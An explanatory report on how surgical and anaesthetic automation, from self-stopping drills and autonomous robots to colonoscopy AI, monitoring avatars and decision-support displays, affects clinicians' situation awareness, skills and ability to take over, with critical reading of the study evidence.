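A surgeon's mental model of the patient is largely spatial. It includes where the tip of the instrument is, what lies behind the visible tissue, and how this patient's anatomy differs from the textbook. Navigation systems supply some of this information, and a few machines act on it by stopping or moving an instrument themselves. A surgeon who loses track of the anatomy or the instrument may have less time to recover than an anaesthetist, because a drill can damage a nerve in a fraction of a second.

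### A drill that stops itself

In a mastoidectomy, a surgeon drills away infected bone behind the ear, close to the facial nerve (which moves the face), the sigmoid sinus (a large vein that drains the brain) and the dura (the membrane around the brain). Ordinary navigation only displays the drill's position. A more automated version, called navigated control, tracks the drill with a camera and stops it at the border of a safe region that someone marked on the scan before the operation.

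*Automation in Surgery* (Luz, Mueller and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment with 14 medical students and newly qualified doctors, none of whom had done a mastoidectomy before. They operated on artificial bones, 3D-printed from scans of real patients, with sensors that recorded any injury to most of the critical structures. After two practice operations by hand, each participant did one operation with the system and one without, in an order the researchers varied. In the bones used for these two operations, the sigmoid sinus lay unusually far out, so a participant who assumed standard anatomy might hit it. Partway through, the researchers stopped the operation and asked SAGAT questions.

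| Measure | With the system | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Time to finish | 100 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Workload (0–20) | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| Frustration (0–20) | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| Time to respond to a sound | 1,151 ms | 1,039 ms |
| Anatomy questions correct (of 3) | 1.0 | 1.64 |

All three injuries were to the sigmoid sinus and would have had severe consequences for a patient. The system is designed to prevent such injuries and plausibly did, but three injuries without it and none with it is weak evidence. An exact test on the paired results gives a p-value of 0.25, so chance alone would often produce a split this uneven. A surgeon who rated the finished bones without knowing which operations had been assisted also judged complications less likely after the assisted ones, a statistically significant difference.

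Participants had worse awareness with the system on one of four measures. They correctly answered fewer questions about the individual patient's anatomy, especially the position of the dura and the sigmoid sinus. They judged their distance from the critical structures about equally well with and without the system. Their memory of which steps they had finished and their estimates of how long the rest would take also did not differ significantly.

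The evidence for that single difference is weak. The researchers had predicted that awareness would fall, so they used a one-tailed test, which detects a difference in one direction only. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also tested four measures. If the system had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

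Even if the difference is real, the machine's decisions about where to stop may not have caused it. The drill also stopped whenever something blocked the camera's view of it, even if nothing critical was near. Participants could not tell a false stop from a real one without looking up from the microscope to read the navigation screen. The interruptions alone could explain the poorer grasp of the anatomy, and Luz and colleagues blame them for most of the extra workload.

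The false stops may also have hidden some of the harm that a better system would do. Each one gave the participant a reason to check the navigation screen, and together they showed that the system could be wrong. A drill that stopped only at real borders would interrupt less, but participants might also trust it more and check the screen less. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a smoothly working version would reduce awareness more or less than this one.

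The same group later had 18 surgeons use distance control, a less automated version that gives surgeons information but leaves the decision to stop to them. It had the same benefits as navigated control, but added less time and workload and reduced awareness less. This agrees with the meta-analysis described earlier, in which people coped better with failures when they still helped choose the action. But distance control also never stops the drill, so it can't interrupt the surgeon by mistake. Either the lower level of automation or the change in the number of interruptions could explain the result.

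Navigated control still had drawbacks for experienced surgeons. In *Impact of navigated-control assistance on performance, workload and situation awareness* (Luz, Manzey and colleagues, 2014), seven experienced surgeons produced better results with it and showed less physiological effort, but they took longer and reported a higher workload. Lower physiological effort and higher reported workload can occur together because a surgeon can be physically calmer when the nerve is safer and still find the machine annoying.

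### If the protection is off

These experiments compared surgery with and without a system whose protection worked. To study takeover, researchers would also have to switch the protection off without warning, or let it miss a border, and see whether the surgeon stopped in time.

Geißler, Wedekind and colleagues (2009) planned an experiment of this kind in *Analyse seltener Fehler bei der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion im Operationssaal*, a German paper on rare errors in operating theatres. Surgeons can switch navigated control off and use the navigation display alone. The foot pedal starts the drill in both modes, but only navigated control stops it at the border. The researchers were concerned that a surgeon who wrongly believed navigated control was on might drill faster and less carefully near a nerve. Pilots have made the same kind of mistake when a flight computer changed mode without their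 noticing.

For the main experiment, the researchers designed a plaster block on which surgeons would drill green fields with the protection on and red fields with it off. They planned to manipulate the system during the task and record whether surgeons knew which mode it was in. The paper reports only a pilot test of the block, in which five surgeons and trainees drilled without navigated control. The pilot measured how much plaster a person could remove in a minute, but not how often surgeons mistake the mode.

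In *Clinical experience with navigation functions for temporal bone surgery*, Strauß, Schaller and colleagues studied distance control and navigated control in 41 patients having operations on the bone around the ear. Researchers could not ethically disable the protection during such an operation to test the surgeon, so that missing experiment would have to use artificial bone.

### Does the system stop trainees from learning?

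A trainee who never has to find the safe border may not learn where it is. The Berlin and Leipzig researchers who ran the first experiment also tested this with 21 medical students, who practised mastoidectomies in five sessions, eleven with navigated control and ten by hand. All of them operated without the system before and after the sessions to show what they had learned.

Both groups improved. On average, the students answered 2.0 of the three anatomy questions correctly after training, up from 1.1. Their estimates of the time remaining were off by about 2 minutes, down from 11. Neither group injured a critical structure in the final operation, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned.

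They argued that this was a true negative result, not a product of the small sample, because the differences between the groups were very small. That is fair for most of the measures, but not for the expert's rating of the finished bone. The groups' improvement on that rating differed by an amount that researchers conventionally call large (a partial eta squared of 0.14), although the difference was not statistically significant. With 21 students, the experiment can't rule out a meaningful effect on the quality of surgery.

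The students also had advantages that trainees might lack with other systems. They could see the bone directly through a microscope and compare it with the navigation screen. The researchers had warned them about false stops, so they had a reason to keep track of the anatomy themselves. In keyhole surgery, where the anatomy is harder to recognise on a camera image, a trainee might rely more on the machine. The researchers suggest that the automatic stop could have helped the students learn, as training wheels help a child learn to cycle.

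### What surgeons report about navigation

Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues, in *Automation in Surgery* (2009), surveyed 213 surgeons at 94 German hospitals. The surgeons used ordinary pointer-based navigation, which shows a position but can't stop an instrument. They did not think it had weakened their own skills, but they expected it to make it harder for novices to develop theirs.

The surgeons surveyed said that navigation improved their situation awareness at all three levels, but in the drilling experiment, navigated control did not improve any of the four awareness measures. Both findings could be right because they concern different devices. A display that shows a surgeon where the pointer is adds information, while a drill that stops by itself also removes a reason to use that information. However, the survey measured only the surgeons' opinions, and people's ratings of their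 own awareness are unreliable.

Answers about specific habits are probably more informative. Most of the surgeons repeatedly checked the navigation's accuracy during long operations, but 42 (about 20%) did not. Seven did not check it even before a critical step. Fifteen, or 7%, said they would follow the system if it conflicted with their own assessment, which would be automation bias. The real proportions could be higher, since few surgeons would want to admit to such habits.

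An inaccurate display can be dangerous even when the surgeon makes every cut. In February 2026, Reuters reported on alleged injuries after operations with the TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. The manufacturer added AI to the device in 2021. According to Reuters, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before that, and of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events afterwards, with at least ten people reportedly injured. Most of the later reports alleged that the system had shown surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

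Two patients had strokes after their operations and sued, alleging that the AI had contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the device, said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any of the alleged injuries.

These reports are not enough to establish whether the AI was responsible, because the FDA does not verify each one and its database is not designed to establish causes. The increase from seven malfunctions to 100 could also reflect wider use or a greater willingness to report problems. To establish a link with the AI, an investigator would have to show that the software displayed the wrong position and that the AI caused the error, rather than, say, poor alignment with the patient's scan. To assess the surgeon's awareness, the investigator would also need to know whether the surgeon had other evidence that the position was wrong,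 such as an unexpected view through the endoscope.

### At the console, away from the patient

Surgeons using the navigation systems above stand over the patient. In most robotic surgery, surgeons sit at a console, typically 2 to 5 metres from the patient according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*. They still make every decision and movement, so they are fully engaged in the operation, but they can lose awareness of the patient.

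*How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Change OR Safety Culture?* (Clanahan and Awad, 2023) describes how operating from a robot's console can make surgeons less aware of the patient and the team. With their heads inside the console, surgeons see an excellent three-dimensional image of the tissue in front of the camera, but they can't see the patient's vital-signs monitor. They may not notice that a colleague has left the room or that two robot arms have collided outside the patient. Muffled loudspeakers can make it hard for the team to hear the surgeon's requests. During long cases, the assistants at the bedside often disengage too.

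In a hypothetical case, a patient starts to bleed during a robotic operation while a closed-loop controller holds the blood pressure steady. The surgeon sees some blood on the camera image but can't see the controller's pump. The anaesthetist sees a normal pressure and may see the blood only on a screen across the room. Each has only part of the information needed to recognise a serious bleed. In open surgery, the surgeon could look up and see the anaesthetist reaching for more fluid, or the anaesthetist could look over the drapes and see the bleeding.

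Teams compensate by talking more and acting earlier. *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery*, a review of earlier studies, cites one in which verbal communication rose by 75% when the surgeon lacked visual cues from the scrub nurses. In another review, *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, the surgeon's awareness improved when the team anticipated the next step and acted before being asked. These findings support the view that awareness belongs partly to the team, but they also mean that the surgeon depends on colleagues to notice what the surgeon misses.

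Some newer consoles are open. *Technology description, initial experience and first impression of HUGO RAS robot platform*, by a Brazilian team with experience of more than 2,000 operations on the closed da Vinci console, describes one where the surgeon wears 3D glasses and looks at a screen. The surgeon can follow what the operating team is doing, but the Brazilian team found that events in the room could also disturb the surgeon's concentration more easily. An open console gives the surgeon access to more information about the patient, but a sensor in the glasses locks the robot's arms if the surgeon looks to the side, so the surgeon has to stop operating to look around for it.

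The evidence on consoles comes mainly from interviews, observation and expert opinion. It gives good reason to expect that a surgeon will learn of a falling blood pressure later at a console than at the bedside, but it does not estimate how much later. However, *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* reports a suggestion that robotic surgery places fewer demands on working memory and leaves surgeons freer to plan, though it also requires more sustained mental effort.

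Getting the robot out of the way adds to the recovery time. Clanahan and Awad's hospital has a protocol for severe bleeding that assigns tasks to five members of the team:

1. The surgeon announces the bleed and tries to control it with the robot's instruments, while the bedside assistant presses on it or clamps it.
2. The anaesthetist checks that the patient's drips are adequate for a transfusion and prepares for open surgery, and the circulating nurse calls for help.
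3. The surgeon says which instruments are safe to move, and the team removes them and detaches the robot's arms, with a target of less than 30 seconds.
4. After the surgeon and nurse have confirmed that they are ready, the team moves the robot away and the surgeon continues by open surgery.

The 30 seconds cover only the third step. The surgeon also has to recognise that the robot can't control the bleeding, and has to scrub in and open the abdomen. The clamp or pressure at the start is crucial because it gives the team more time, as ventilating by hand does when a ventilator fails. Clanahan and Awad cite studies in which training made teams faster at detaching the robot, but the robots in those studies did only what the surgeon commanded.

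### When the robot performs steps itself

An autonomous robot would change the surgeon's role more fundamentally. Like an anaesthetist who leaves the pump to a controller, a surgeon who watches a robot dissect has fewer chances to learn from how the patient's tissue responds. If the robot makes a mistake, the surgeon has to distinguish it from an unfamiliar way of doing the step and stop the robot before it cuts anything important.

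A surgeon supervising a robot may have very little time to stop a bad movement. In a robot that operated on rabbits in 2026, the controller limited the instruments to 50 millimetres a second. At that speed, an instrument would travel 25 millimetres in the half-second that an alert person might take to react. Robots usually move more slowly near delicate tissue, but a surgeon who first had to work out what the robot was doing would need more than half a second. Surgeons can't count on seeing and stopping every bad movement in time, so designers also need to limit where and how fast the robot can move.

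The rabbit experiments appear in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Seoul. The lead author and several colleagues are affiliated with a robotics company, Rosota. The team attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. They then trained software on these recordings to control two robot arms and tested it on four other live rabbits, including having it divide the tissue with an electrical instrument.

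The robot completed three of the four operations. With so few animals, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. In all four operations, a surgeon told the robot which phase to perform: approach, lift, approach for the cut, or cut. The researchers had intended the software to recognise the phase from the video, but this failed with the camera they used on the rabbits. A person could also block the electrical instrument through a separate safety control.

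The software's failure to recognise the phase may have helped keep the surgeon aware, because a person who decides when to move on has to judge whether the last step worked. But pressing a key four times in an operation gives the surgeon less to do than controlling the instruments. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy, and their experiment tested the robot rather than how well the surgeon followed what it was doing.

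The clearest demonstration of a robot operating without help used tissue from dead pigs. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to clip and cut the duct and artery, a step in gallbladder removal. One part of the software processes the video and issues instructions in ordinary language, such as to grasp the gallbladder or place a clip, and another part turns each instruction into movements. If the robot misses a grasp, the first part can issue a correction.

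The researchers tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not been trained on, and it completed the procedure on all eight without anyone intervening. Eight successes don't rule out a high failure rate, since a robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still complete eight in a row about one time in 20. The tissue also didn't bleed or move with breathing, and the robot performed only part of the operation. Across the two projects, people intervened least in bench tests and did more in live animals, but the tasks and robots were too different for a direct comparison.

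Most other research concerns robots that help a surgeon rather than operate alone. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of such assistants. About 70% of the studies concerned robots that moved the camera, and most of the rest concerned robots that held tissue, helped with stitches or sucked up blood. Researchers had tested 62% of the robots on artificial models, and the others in simulations or on tissue outside the body. In several studies, surgeons finished faster and reported a lower workload when a robot moved the camera, so such automation may well free attention for the operation.

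But the studies of surgeons at a console in that review measured things such as task time, workload, confidence and how long instruments stayed out of view. None measured how long a surgeon took to regain control after the assistant failed, and nobody appears to have published that measurement for any autonomous surgical robot. The driving experiment described earlier timed takeovers at a da Vinci console, but the participants were taking over a simulated car.

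### Fewer polyps found without the software

All the problems above can arise within a single operation, but deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, develops over months or years. An anaesthetist who has lost track of a bleed can recover by looking at the pump and the suction bottle, and an alarm may prompt her to do so. An alarm that the software has failed doesn't help a doctor who has lost the skill of spotting flat polyps, because he may look at the right part of the screen and still miss one. He could be fully aware of what the software was doing and still do poorly when he had to take over from it.

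The best-known evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. Software can mark possible polyps on the live video. Researchers usually judge performance by the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, which had introduced AI software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the examination date determined whether the endoscopist used the software. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval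 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggested that endoscopists who regularly used the software had become less focused and less motivated when they had to work without it.

Unlike participants in the laboratory experiments on automation failure, the endoscopists knew that the software was off, so they were not waiting for a machine to alert them, and no one asked them to take over in the middle of a task. If exposure to the software caused the decline, its effect carried over to examinations done without it.

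The researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to be exposed to the software, so there are several other possible explanations for the drop in adenoma detection. One is that the patients were different. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower once the software had been introduced, but patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not adjust for.

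Workload could have mattered too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. Tired or hurried endoscopists would probably find fewer adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI. Adjusting for patients' age and sex does not rule this out.

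The results of the examinations with the software are also hard to explain by deskilling alone. The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% before they had the software, although such software has generally increased detection in randomised trials. It may have made up for only part of the lost skill, but something else, such as a busier clinic or healthier patients, could equally have lowered detection in examinations both with and without the software. The difference between the two rates is small enough to be due to chance, so this comparison raises doubts about the deskilling explanation without refuting it.

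The speed of the decline is another reason for caution. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study. By the end of the second period, they had used the software in an average of only about 39 examinations each, and nearly half of their examinations were still unassisted. It would be surprising if such experienced doctors had lost the ability to recognise adenomas through lack of practice in three months.

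A change of habit is more plausible. An endoscopist used to seeing polyps marked on the screen may search the bowel wall less thoroughly, even when the software is off. Detection might then recover soon after the endoscopist noticed the habit, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild. To tell a changed habit from a lost skill, researchers would have to follow endoscopists for longer and test them on recorded examinations with known polyps, which would keep the patients and workload the same between tests.

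## What should the machine show to keep the clinician's picture current?

A better display might prevent some of the lapses that develop within a single operation, though it could not restore a skill that an endoscopist had lost. The second anaesthetist's pump displayed its rate throughout, but he did not realise that his patient was bleeding. Designers have tried to make such facts harder to miss by drawing the patient's condition as a picture, turning it into sound, and adding predictions and reasons. Most experiments on these designs test whether clinicians take in more information. Noticing more does not necessarily help them recover a patient faster after a machine fails, and few experiments have checked whether it does.

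### The patient's state at a glance

A conventional monitor shows each vital sign as a number or a waveform, and the anaesthetist has to read them one at a time and then combine them. Milovanovic, Braun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Avatar-based versus conventional patient monitoring with distant vision* that 95 could be a normal heart rate, oxygen saturation or systolic blood pressure, so the anaesthetist also has to keep track of which vital sign each number measures.

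The Visual Patient Avatar, which researchers at the University Hospital Zurich developed and Philips now sells, uses a drawing of a body to show the same measurements. According to *Improving Visual-Patient-Avatar Design Prior to Its Clinical Release*, the body pulses firmly when blood pressure is high, turns purple when oxygen saturation is low and closes its eyes when brain activity is low. The software sorts each measurement into safe or unsafe, so the clinician doesn't have to compare it with a threshold. *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future* traces the idea to Synthetic Vision, a cockpit display that uses flight data to draw the view through the windscreen.

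David Tscholl and his colleagues in Zurich have tested the avatar in a series of studies. In an early one, *Using an animated patient avatar to improve perception of vital sign information*, Weiss, Seifert and colleagues (2018) briefly showed 32 anaesthesia professionals the same scenarios on the avatar and on a conventional monitor, then asked them to recall the patient's status. They recalled nine vital signs correctly with the avatar and five with the monitor. With the avatar, they also felt more certain of their answers and rated their workload lower (60 against 76 on the NASA questionnaire), although their only introduction to it was a short video. An eye-tracking study, *The Mechanisms Responsible for Improved Information Transfer in Avatar-Based Patient Monitoring*, offers a partial explanation. Anaesthetists looked at more of the vital signs in the same time when they used the avatar.

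The gain was smaller among intensive care staff. In *Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload* (Bergauer, Braun and colleagues, 2023), 25 nurses and 25 doctors made about 25% more correct assessments with the avatar. The gain was largest at a distance. Milovanovic and colleagues asked 28 anaesthesia staff to judge 11 vital signs from 16 metres away. In one scenario, the median number correct was 1 with the conventional screen and 9 when the avatar appeared beside it. An anaesthetist supervising two theatres could therefore learn a good deal about a patient from the doorway.

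However, for most of the vital signs, participants only had to say whether the value was too low, safe or too high. The avatar displays that judgement, while people reading a number have to make it themselves. The researchers also left out the alarms and coloured highlighting of abnormal values that ordinary monitors have. The avatar's advantage may also disappear when people have time to read. On a central monitor showing several patients, participants remembered more vital signs with the avatar after looking for 10 seconds (a median of 11 instead of 7), but there was no significant difference after 30 seconds.

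One simulation came closer to measuring recovery, because it timed treatment as well as recognition. Fifty-two anaesthesia teams managed ten-minute emergencies using the conventional monitor, the avatar, or both side by side. Teams with only the avatar named the correct cause sooner than teams with the conventional monitor. At any given moment, teams that had not yet named it were about 78% more likely to do so if they had only the avatar. But they did not carry out the critical tasks any sooner. The hazard ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no difference, and the confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.15 is compatible with a modest delay or gain. Teams with both displays were not meaningfully slower than those with the conventional monitor, and may have been slightly faster.

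The participants had used conventional monitors for years but had hardly used the avatar, so practice might have improved their results with it. Even so, better comprehension did not make them act faster. The experiment compared monitors, so it can't show how teams would manage after a controller stopped.

The avatar also would not have helped the second anaesthetist much, because it would have shown the same normal blood pressure as his monitor. An avatar makes the vital signs quicker to read, but it cannot show a decline that a controller is masking.

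### The patient's state without looking

Anaesthetists look directly at the monitor only about 5% of the time, according to observations cited by Milovanovic and colleagues, but they can hear it while they do other things. Since the 1980s, pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through a finger clip, have beeped with each heartbeat at a pitch that drops as oxygen saturation falls. Turning data into sound is called sonification. The 2026 review *Pulse Oximetry* reports that, in simulations, anaesthetists who heard a variable-pitch tone detected low oxygen faster and intervened earlier than those who heard a fixed pitch. This is one of the few results in which a display changed what clinicians did as well as what they noticed.

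A pulse oximeter's tone conveys the direction of a change in oxygen saturation better than its size. *A comparison of linear and logarithmic auditory tones in pulse oximeters*, by Brown, Edworthy and Sneyd, describes an earlier experiment in which anaesthetists listened to pairs of tones from a commercial device. When the saturation differed by 20 percentage points, their median estimate was 5 points.

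Part of the trouble is that the tone rises in equal steps of frequency, but people hear pitch as a ratio. In the linear scale that Brown and colleagues tested, which copies that device, a saturation of 70% is played at 620 hertz, and each 2-point rise adds 20 hertz. A semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys, is always a rise of about 5.9%. Going from 620 to 640 hertz is a rise of 3.2%, or roughly half a semitone, while going from 900 to 920 is a rise of 2.2%. The steps are therefore hardest to hear near 100%, where a patient's decline begins. A fall from 100% to 90% lowers the tone by only two semitones.

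Brown and colleagues compared this scale with one that moved a full semitone for every 2 points, so that the same fall would lower the tone by five semitones. Forty anaesthetists estimated saturation more accurately with the semitone scale, with an average error of 1.6 points instead of 2.4. However, they wore headphones in a quiet room and heard a reference tone before each test tone, and neither condition holds in an operating theatre. Tones also differ between devices. Brown and colleagues cite measurements in which the tone for 85% ranged from 375 to 844 hertz, depending on the oximeter, while the tone for 99% was as low as 469 hertz, so low saturation on one device can sound higher than normal saturation on another. Loeb, Brecknell and Sanderson, in *The Sounds of Desaturation*, surveyed 21 oximeters because manufacturers had never agreed on a standard.

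Monitors can mark clinically important thresholds by adding effects to their tones. In *Evaluation of an enhanced pulse oximeter auditory display*, Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) added a tremolo and a brighter timbre to the tone to distinguish target, low and critical oxygen saturation. Twenty experienced anaesthetists, distracted by paperwork and interruptions, supervised an actor playing a junior colleague during simulated airway surgery.

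| | Enhanced tone | Standard tone plus alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to or from the target range detected | 100% | 73.2% |
| Time to detect them | 3.3 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| New range identified correctly | 100% | 57.1% |

A saving of 24 seconds is substantial when a patient may have only a minute or two. But the participants had good reason to listen, because the researchers had hidden the saturation number and told them to report every change. Anaesthetists who weren't expecting a test might notice less, and on a real monitor they could also read the number. The experiment timed only noticing, the first of the six steps in recovery.

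Other researchers are extending the approach to the heart. *ST Elevation Sonification of a 12-Lead ECG* describes sounds that alert clinicians to a change in the electrocardiogram that indicates a heart attack. The designers ruled out spoken words because speech would interrupt the team's conversation.

Like the avatar, sound can hide a patient's decline when a controller is compensating for it. If a ventilator raises the oxygen supply to keep saturation at 96%, the pulse oximeter's beep stays at the same pitch while the lungs get worse. To hear the decline, the clinician would need a sound linked to the oxygen supply.

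### What the controller is doing

A clinician who may have to take over needs to know what mode the controller is in, how much treatment it is giving, how that amount has changed, and how much more it can give.

The mode on the screen should reflect what the device is doing, which can differ from its setting. In the heart surgery incidents described earlier, the physicians believed the drug was off while it was flowing into the patient. Showing the measured flow beside the setting might have exposed the mismatch. If a controller changes mode by itself, for instance by continuing the last dose because the pressure signal has dropped out, staff need to know that it changed and why.

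The anaesthetist would learn more from a small graph of the dose over the last hour than from the current rate alone, because 12 millilitres per hour could be normal for one patient and three times the earlier rate for another. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed seven intensive care doctors and nurses in Bristol, and several said they rely on trends more than on single readings. The interviews were about decision-support software, but the preference makes at least as much sense for a controller.

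The display can also estimate how soon the controller will reach its limit:

time to limit = (maximum rate − present rate) ÷ rise per minute

A pump running at 12 millilitres per hour, with its rate rising by 0.4 each minute, would reach its maximum of 15 in 7.5 minutes. This estimate assumes that the rate keeps rising steadily, so it will be too long if the patient starts to bleed faster. But an anaesthetist can plan around this time more easily than around an obscure pump setting, for example by checking whether blood will arrive before then.

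These displays could shorten the step in recovery where clinicians find out what the machine was doing. An anaesthetist who could see the last hour's doses after a pump stopped would at least know what rate to restart it at and that the patient had been needing more and more of the drug. This argument rests on how controllers work, and researchers could test it by stopping a controller in a simulator with and without the dose history on display.

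### Alarms on effort

In the earlier masking example, an alert on the controller's effort, meaning the dose or other treatment it is giving, sounded well before the blood pressure fell. The reason lies in the rule that the controller follows. Each correction cancels the latest fall in pressure, so the pressure shows only the part of the problem that the controller has not yet corrected. The dose, however, is a running total:

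present pump rate = starting rate + all the corrections so far

If the controller in the first worked example makes one correction a minute, its pump rate doubles after 10 minutes, triples after 20 and reaches the maximum after about 28. An alarm set to sound at a pressure of 60 mmHg would stay silent throughout.

The drawback is false alarms, since blood loss is only one reason for a rising dose. Suppose 1,000 patients have operations with such a controller and 20 of them bleed without anyone noticing at first. The table gives invented figures for an alarm at two settings.

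| Alarm sounds when the rate | Time until it sounds | Bleeds detected (of 20) | Alarms in patients who are not bleeding (of 980) | Share of alarms that mean bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 10 minutes | 18 | 147 | 11% |
| Triples | 20 minutes | 16 | 39 | 29% |

With the earlier setting, about nine alarms in ten would have some cause other than bleeding. The alarm is wrong for only 15% of the patients who aren't bleeding, but they far outnumber those who are. Staff who had checked for bleeding a dozen times and found none might reasonably stop checking, much as trainee surgeons grew frustrated with a drill that kept stopping for no good reason. The later setting would produce about a third as many alarms, but the bleeding patients would wait ten minutes longer.

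Some of the 147 would still be useful, since the anaesthetist would also want to know if the anaesthetic was too deep. The alarm is a nuisance mainly if it makes her search for the cause from scratch. A designer could show the anaesthetic dose on the same graph, or use a silent message when the rate doubles and a sound only when it triples. The wording would matter too, because one more unexplained tone would probably add to the confusion. Milovanovic and colleagues cite a trial in which accuracy with standard alarm sounds was only 20%.

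An effort alarm also needs a sensible baseline. If the pump starts at a tiny dose, doubling it may mean nothing. If the patient is already bleeding when the software records the starting dose, the alarm will sound late. The alarm should also respond to falls in dose, because a drop may be the only on-screen sign that the pressure sensor has slipped.

### What the machine expects

Forecasts could help with projection, the third of Endsley's levels, but a controller makes it harder to choose what to forecast. While the controller is holding a patient's blood pressure on target, a correct forecast will only show it staying there, so the anaesthetist learns nothing new. She would learn more from a forecast of the dose the patient will need in ten minutes, or of how the pressure would change if the pump stopped.

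The Zurich group has designed a way to show predictions on its avatar. *Using Visual Patient to Show Vital Sign Predictions* (Malorgio, Henckert and colleagues, 2023) describes white dashed outlines that appear over the body to show which vital sign will change and in which direction. The sooner the predicted change, the more often the outline appears. An urgent prediction flashes and returns every 7 seconds, a less urgent one returns every 14 seconds without flashing, and the least urgent is faint and returns every 28 seconds.

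Seventy anaesthetists and intensive care doctors each watched 33 short videos of an avatar showing predicted changes in a patient. They identified the predicted change in 91.7% of cases, but both the change and its urgency in only 74.3%. Nearly two-thirds of those who answered a later survey agreed that the urgencies were hard to tell apart. This is a weakness because clinicians need to know the timing to decide whether to treat now or send for help first. Practice may solve much of the problem, since participants improved as they went along and six people who already knew the avatar scored 94.4% in a pilot test.

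The videos showed one prediction at a time on an otherwise healthy patient, and the participants had nothing else to do. Under these conditions, doctors could usually read the symbols. The test involved no treatment, so it couldn't show whether they would act sooner, or act wisely when a prediction was wrong.

The outlines show what may happen and when, but not how likely it is. A 30% chance of low blood pressure would look the same as a 90% chance, though a doctor might watch and wait at 30% and treat at 90%.

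### How sure it is, and why

Some of the clinicians in Bristol were wary of software that tells them what to do. One doctor was uncomfortable with being recommended an action and wanted to see the data and decide independently. A nurse thought colleagues would accept "options available to you" more readily than an instruction. The clinicians asked for a short summary inside the systems they already use, with more detail a click away. They also pointed out that a computer lacks what a clinician learns at the bedside. But Clark and colleagues spoke to no consultants, and each group interview lasted about 35 minutes. The clinicians were also describing what they would like, which may differ from what helps them.

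Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied what doctors did with such information. After observing six intensive care teams on their rounds, they gave 25 doctors in specialist training four difficult sepsis cases from real records and asked them to think aloud. In three of the four cases, the doctors also had an AI display. Every display used the same software, which found the 100 most similar past patients and reported on them. Depending on the display, the doctor saw what was unusual about the case, the risk of death, what other clinicians had done, how patients had fared under each treatment, or a recommended plan.

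Showing uncertainty was useful when it helped doctors decide what to do next. One doctor read that a patient was as likely as not to need drugs to raise her blood pressure, agreed, and decided to give a small amount of fluid and see how she responded. When the software showed no real difference between treatments, some doctors felt free to choose one and proceed. But the software gave no recommendation for a plan that fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received, which some doctors found frustrating. This was arguably the right design, because a percentage calculated from so few patients would look more reliable than it was.

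Merely seeing an option mentioned also seems to have influenced the doctors, regardless of what the software said about it. For one patient who had received a lot of fluid, every version of the display mentioned diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered diuretics, compared with one of the six who had no AI. These numbers are small, and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. A mention could remind a doctor of a forgotten option, but the result also supports a Bristol doctor's worry that someone offered three options may never think of a fourth.

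### Do reasons keep people engaged?

Supporters of AI explanations also hope that explanations will keep clinicians thinking about the patient instead of simply obeying the AI. Sivaraman and colleagues saw this happen with one kind of information. When the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which the notes appeared to contradict, four of the five doctors who saw it looked for further evidence about the heart and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. By contrast, a list of features the patient shared with similar patients, which resembles a common form of AI explanation, had no visible influence on anyone.

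So clinicians can ignore an explanation. In the earlier eye-tracking experiment, doctors did not look significantly more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, which is another reason to doubt that explanations help. Sivaraman and colleagues add that, in the wider research, explanations have had mixed effects on how well people perform with AI.

Explanations might also make bad advice more convincing. One of the Bristol doctors said that a list of factors supporting a patient's move out of intensive care would earn more trust than a bare statement that the patient was ready to leave. But software can also list supporting factors for a wrong recommendation. Some doctors in the sepsis study came up with their own justification when a recommended plan surprised them, and ended up agreeing with the software. The study did not score decisions as right or wrong, so it can't show how often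 this led to mistakes.

The software compared patients who had received different treatments in the past. Doctors tend to give less treatment to patients who are less ill, and those patients often do better whether or not the lighter treatment helped. For one patient, the display showed the best outcomes with neither fluids nor blood pressure drugs. A surprised doctor reasoned that a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure. That was worth checking, but the outcomes may have looked best only because untreated patients had been healthier to begin with. An honest explanation would need to include that possibility, which a list of the patient's most important measurements would leave out.

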